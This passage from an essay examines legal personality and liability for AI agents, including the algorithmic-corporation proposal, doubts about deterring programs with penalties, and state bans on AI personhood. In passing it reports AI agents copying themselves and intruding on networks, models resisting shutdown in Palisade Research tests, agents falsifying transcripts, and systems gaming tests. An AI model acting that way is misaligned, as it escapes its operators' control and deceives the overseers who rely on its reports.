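*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that programs should run companies, under much stricter rules. It begins with a story set in 2030, in which a man lets his AI assistant fix his slow internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and brings in some cheap open-source programs. Three months later, FBI agents tell the man that his home network has been using a defence contractor's network. By then some of the programs no longer exist, and the others deny responsibility.

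Arbel and colleagues argue that tracing a software agent's act to a human isn't enough. The human may be abroad, dead or unable to pay damages. Even a careful human who can pay can't watch every decision, because constant supervision would cost more than the program is worth. They compare the agent to a shop worker who commits murder. The law may sometimes hold the employer liable, but it would be strange if only the employer faced consequences, since the worker could have prevented the murder simply by not committing it.

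The hypothetical bot poses this kind of risk, because human review still leaves some chance of losing the database. Arbel and colleagues would try to reduce that risk by giving the bot itself something to lose.

A penalty has to fall on the right program, which can be difficult. Suppose Anna and Betty are twins, and Anna gets the blame whenever either of them does something wrong. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't change what Betty does. If the twins care only that one of them gets what she wants, Anna will happily confess to everything while Betty keeps doing wrong, so a court has to punish both.

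The same problem would arise with the Hugging Face intrusion, where about 700 of some 1,200 software agents in contact with one another carried out the attack. If all 1,200 were pursuing one goal, shutting down the 700 would leave about 500 to continue. If each was only trying to pass its own test, shutting down one would not affect the rest.

A program can also change so much that it is unclear whether it is still the same program. After the invented bot wipes the database, the voters might remove the faulty change and then replace most of the other code. A penalty imposed a year later would apply to a program with the same name as version 301 but little of its code.

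Some evidence suggests that models respond to how people draw these boundaries. Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research in which several AI models interfered with attempts to shut them down, and did so more often when their instructions warned that the machine held their only copy. This suggests that deleting one copy may be a weak threat when others survive, though it doesn't show that a model fears death.

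### The algorithmic corporation

To avoid having to count programs, Arbel and colleagues would make a company the unit the law deals with, which they call an algorithmic corporation, or A-corp. AI systems would run it, but identified humans would own it, and a public registry would list both the company and its owners. This would be a large change from current practice because, as they note, companies formed in the United States no longer have to report their owners to the Treasury.

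Each A-corp would have a secret digital key, and the law would treat an act as the A-corp's only if it carried a certificate made with that key. The AI system in charge could give other programs limited permissions, such as to spend up to $100. A bank or shop could check a permission in a fraction of a second. If a program misused its permission, the A-corp would be liable and could not argue that the program had exceeded its authority.

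The company's money is supposed to give the AI system in charge a reason to avoid incurring damages, because the system needs computing power to pursue any goal, and computing power costs money. The system would also have a reason to share control only with programs that had the same goals. An A-corp that chose badly would waste its money and disappear. Arbel and colleagues expect the surviving A-corps to behave like single actors with stable goals, however many programs they contain.

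The owners would normally risk only what they had put in, as with other companies. A court could still hold an owner personally liable for being careless, mixing personal and company money, or giving the company too little to operate responsibly. Arbel and colleagues think that the law will eventually have to make A-corps compulsory for AI systems that act in public, because accident victims can't choose whose program harms them. To answer LoPucki's point about weak jurisdictions, they propose that large countries refuse unregistered systems access to their markets and computing power.

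The owners may undermine this plan. Losing money can deter an A-corp's AI system only if the system expects to use that money later, but the owners could take the money out as dividends. Arbel and colleagues recognise this and suggest that owners might let a successful system spend some of the profits on its own goals, though most owners would probably be reluctant to agree.

### Can a penalty deter a program?

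Arbel and colleagues argue that AI systems already change their plans when a method's drawbacks increase or it stops working, and that a legal penalty is another drawback. They stress that responding to penalties requires only goal-directed behaviour, not feelings. They built an online simulation in which readers can change the penalties and see how language models respond.

A model that weighs a penalty in a simulation has been told about the penalty. The hypothetical bot wiped a database by running a change whose effect nobody had tested, not by choosing to wipe it and accept the consequences. A penalty could have helped only by making the bot test its changes first, and to do that, the bot would have needed to identify them as potentially dangerous.

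The threat of damages has little effect on a program that will have stopped running before anyone files a claim, unless its goals include the welfare of the company it leaves behind. Many programs exist for one task and finish within hours, while a lawsuit can take years.

Penalties can also encourage agents to hide what they did. Software agents in the Hugging Face case falsified parts of some transcripts even though they faced no fine, and a program that could lose money would have another reason to alter its logs.

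*Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) raises further doubts about sanctions such as confiscating a program's assets or deleting it. Developers and users may not want to build in penalties that could lose them business. Disabling a program that is more capable than the people trying to do so may be impossible in practice. And a program's motives may be so unlike those of a person or company that the threat of sanctions has no effect.

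Kolt's alternative comes from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who thought that a working legal system needs people who not only avoid punishment but also treat its rules as standards for judging their own conduct and other people's. Hart called this the "internal point of view". An AI system trained to take it would obey the law even when nobody was watching, and would follow a rule's purpose as well as its wording.

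Kolt uses an example from the security expert Bruce Schneier to show why wording isn't enough. Schneier imagined an AI system that was given all the world's financial information and laws and told to make as much profit as it legally could. The system might find loopholes that no human could understand. A penalty for breaking the law would not help, because the system would not have broken it.

Nobody yet knows how to train a system to see itself as bound by law, or how to distinguish that from ordinary obedience. Kolt notes that AI systems often score well on a test without doing what the test is meant to measure. Even if the training worked, it would prevent only some harm. A law-abiding agent that accidentally wiped a database would still need money to pay for the damage.

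### Too little money, and a convenient shield

An A-corp can be judgment-proof too. Suppose the hobbyist in the invented case puts the bot into a company with $2,000, enough to pay for the bot's server and AI model for a few months. Human review would cost $5,000 and save this company an average of $30 a year (1.5% of $2,000), so the bot would have no financial reason to buy it.

In *Of, for, and by the People* (2017), Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant warned that people would use electronic persons to avoid liability. They cited the International Tin Council, through which governments tried to keep up the price of tin. It ran out of money in 1985, owing hundreds of millions of pounds. The House of Lords held that its creditors could not claim from the member governments, because the council was a separate legal person. A manufacturer could likewise use a robot's legal personality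 to avoid liability.

Diamantis's later proposal, to treat a company as the employer of its algorithms, avoids this danger because the company stays liable.

Supporters of A-corps can reply that businesses already use companies to limit their liability, and that courts can remedy the worst abuses. But those remedies are uncertain, as the case of the taxi owner with ten thinly insured companies showed. Arbel and colleagues want judges to be much less tolerant of such arrangements when AI systems run the companies.

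Requiring the agent to hold a minimum amount of capital or insurance would help, but requiring the same of its human operator would help just as much. Legal personality adds most when there is no such operator.

### State laws against AI personhood

Legislators in twelve American states have introduced bills since 2022 to rule out legal personality for AI, according to *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, a summary of research on these laws. Four have passed, in Idaho (2022), North Dakota (2023), Utah (2024) and Tennessee (2026). Some later lists are out of date. For example, The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) still listed Tennessee's bill as pending in June, although JD Supra's *Proposed State AI Law Update* (2026) had reported in April that the legislature had passed it.

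Oklahoma's House voted 94 to 2 to ban AI personhood, after the sponsor, Cody Maynard, said that AI should have no more rights "than a hammer would", as quoted in SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*. The bill then seems to have stalled in the Senate. Legilist's *HB 3546* (2026) shows no action after 21 April, and HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) described a law on AI in schools as one of the state's few exceptions to its general lack of AI rules.

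The motives for the bills include religious belief, child safety and liability. The Regulatory Review reports that Maynard wanted to stop companies from shifting "accidents onto the AI". That worry is reasonable and close to the one Bryson and her co-authors raised. But a ban doesn't decide which human should pay. California's rule that defendants can't blame an AI system's autonomy deals with the problem more directly, without settling whether a program could ever be a legal person.

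The bans may also not cover the arrangements that Bayern and Arbel describe. Utah's law forbids government bodies from granting or recognising legal personhood for AI, but in a memberless LLC or an A-corp the legal person is the company. A Utah judge could therefore let a victim sue the company without treating the software as a person.

Ohio's pending bill would go further by also denying AI systems legal rights as managers or property owners, according to *Most States Are Regulating AI Despite President Trump's Opposition to State-Level Laws*. That might stop an Ohio company from putting a program in charge, though a founder could register the company elsewhere.

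None of the laws has an expiry date. The Regulatory Review recommends that legislatures set one, for example after ten years, so that they have to reconsider the question as AI changes. The Nonhuman Rights Project is also challenging Utah's law in court, arguing that the law violates the separation of powers.

### What the firm would recover from the bot

In the invented case, suppose the law lets the firm sue the bot's $2,000 company, and a court finds the bot careless, as it would find a human programmer who did the same. The hobbyist has $58,000 left after paying for the company.

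The table shows the most the firm could collect of its $400,000 loss if the court accepts lost data as a kind of damage that negligence law covers.

| Who is liable | If the hobbyist was careless | If the hobbyist was careful |
|---|---|---|
| The hobbyist, with no company for the bot | $60,000 | $0 |
| The bot's company and the hobbyist | $60,000 | $2,000 |
| The bot's company only | $2,000 | $2,000 |
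| The bot's company, with $400,000 of insurance | $400,000 | $400,000 |

If the hobbyist was careless, the firm gains nothing by suing the bot as well, because the bot's $2,000 came out of the hobbyist's $60,000. If the firm could sue only the bot, it would recover $58,000 less. If the hobbyist was careful, the firm gains only $2,000 from being able to sue the bot's company, unless a judge decides that the company had too little money and makes the hobbyist pay as well.

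Legal personality could help the firm more in variant B, where a company operates the bot. If the bot were a legal person that could be careless, the company could be vicariously liable for it. A court might treat the bot as the company's employee and let the firm collect from the company's own assets, even if all the human staff had taken reasonable care. To avoid this, the company's lawyers would advise putting the bot into a separate subsidiary and describing it as an independent contractor.

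In variant C, if the bot had its own company, the firm would not have to prove that the fifty volunteers were partners. But if only the bot had the key to the shared wallet, the firm would be paid only if the bot complied with a court order.
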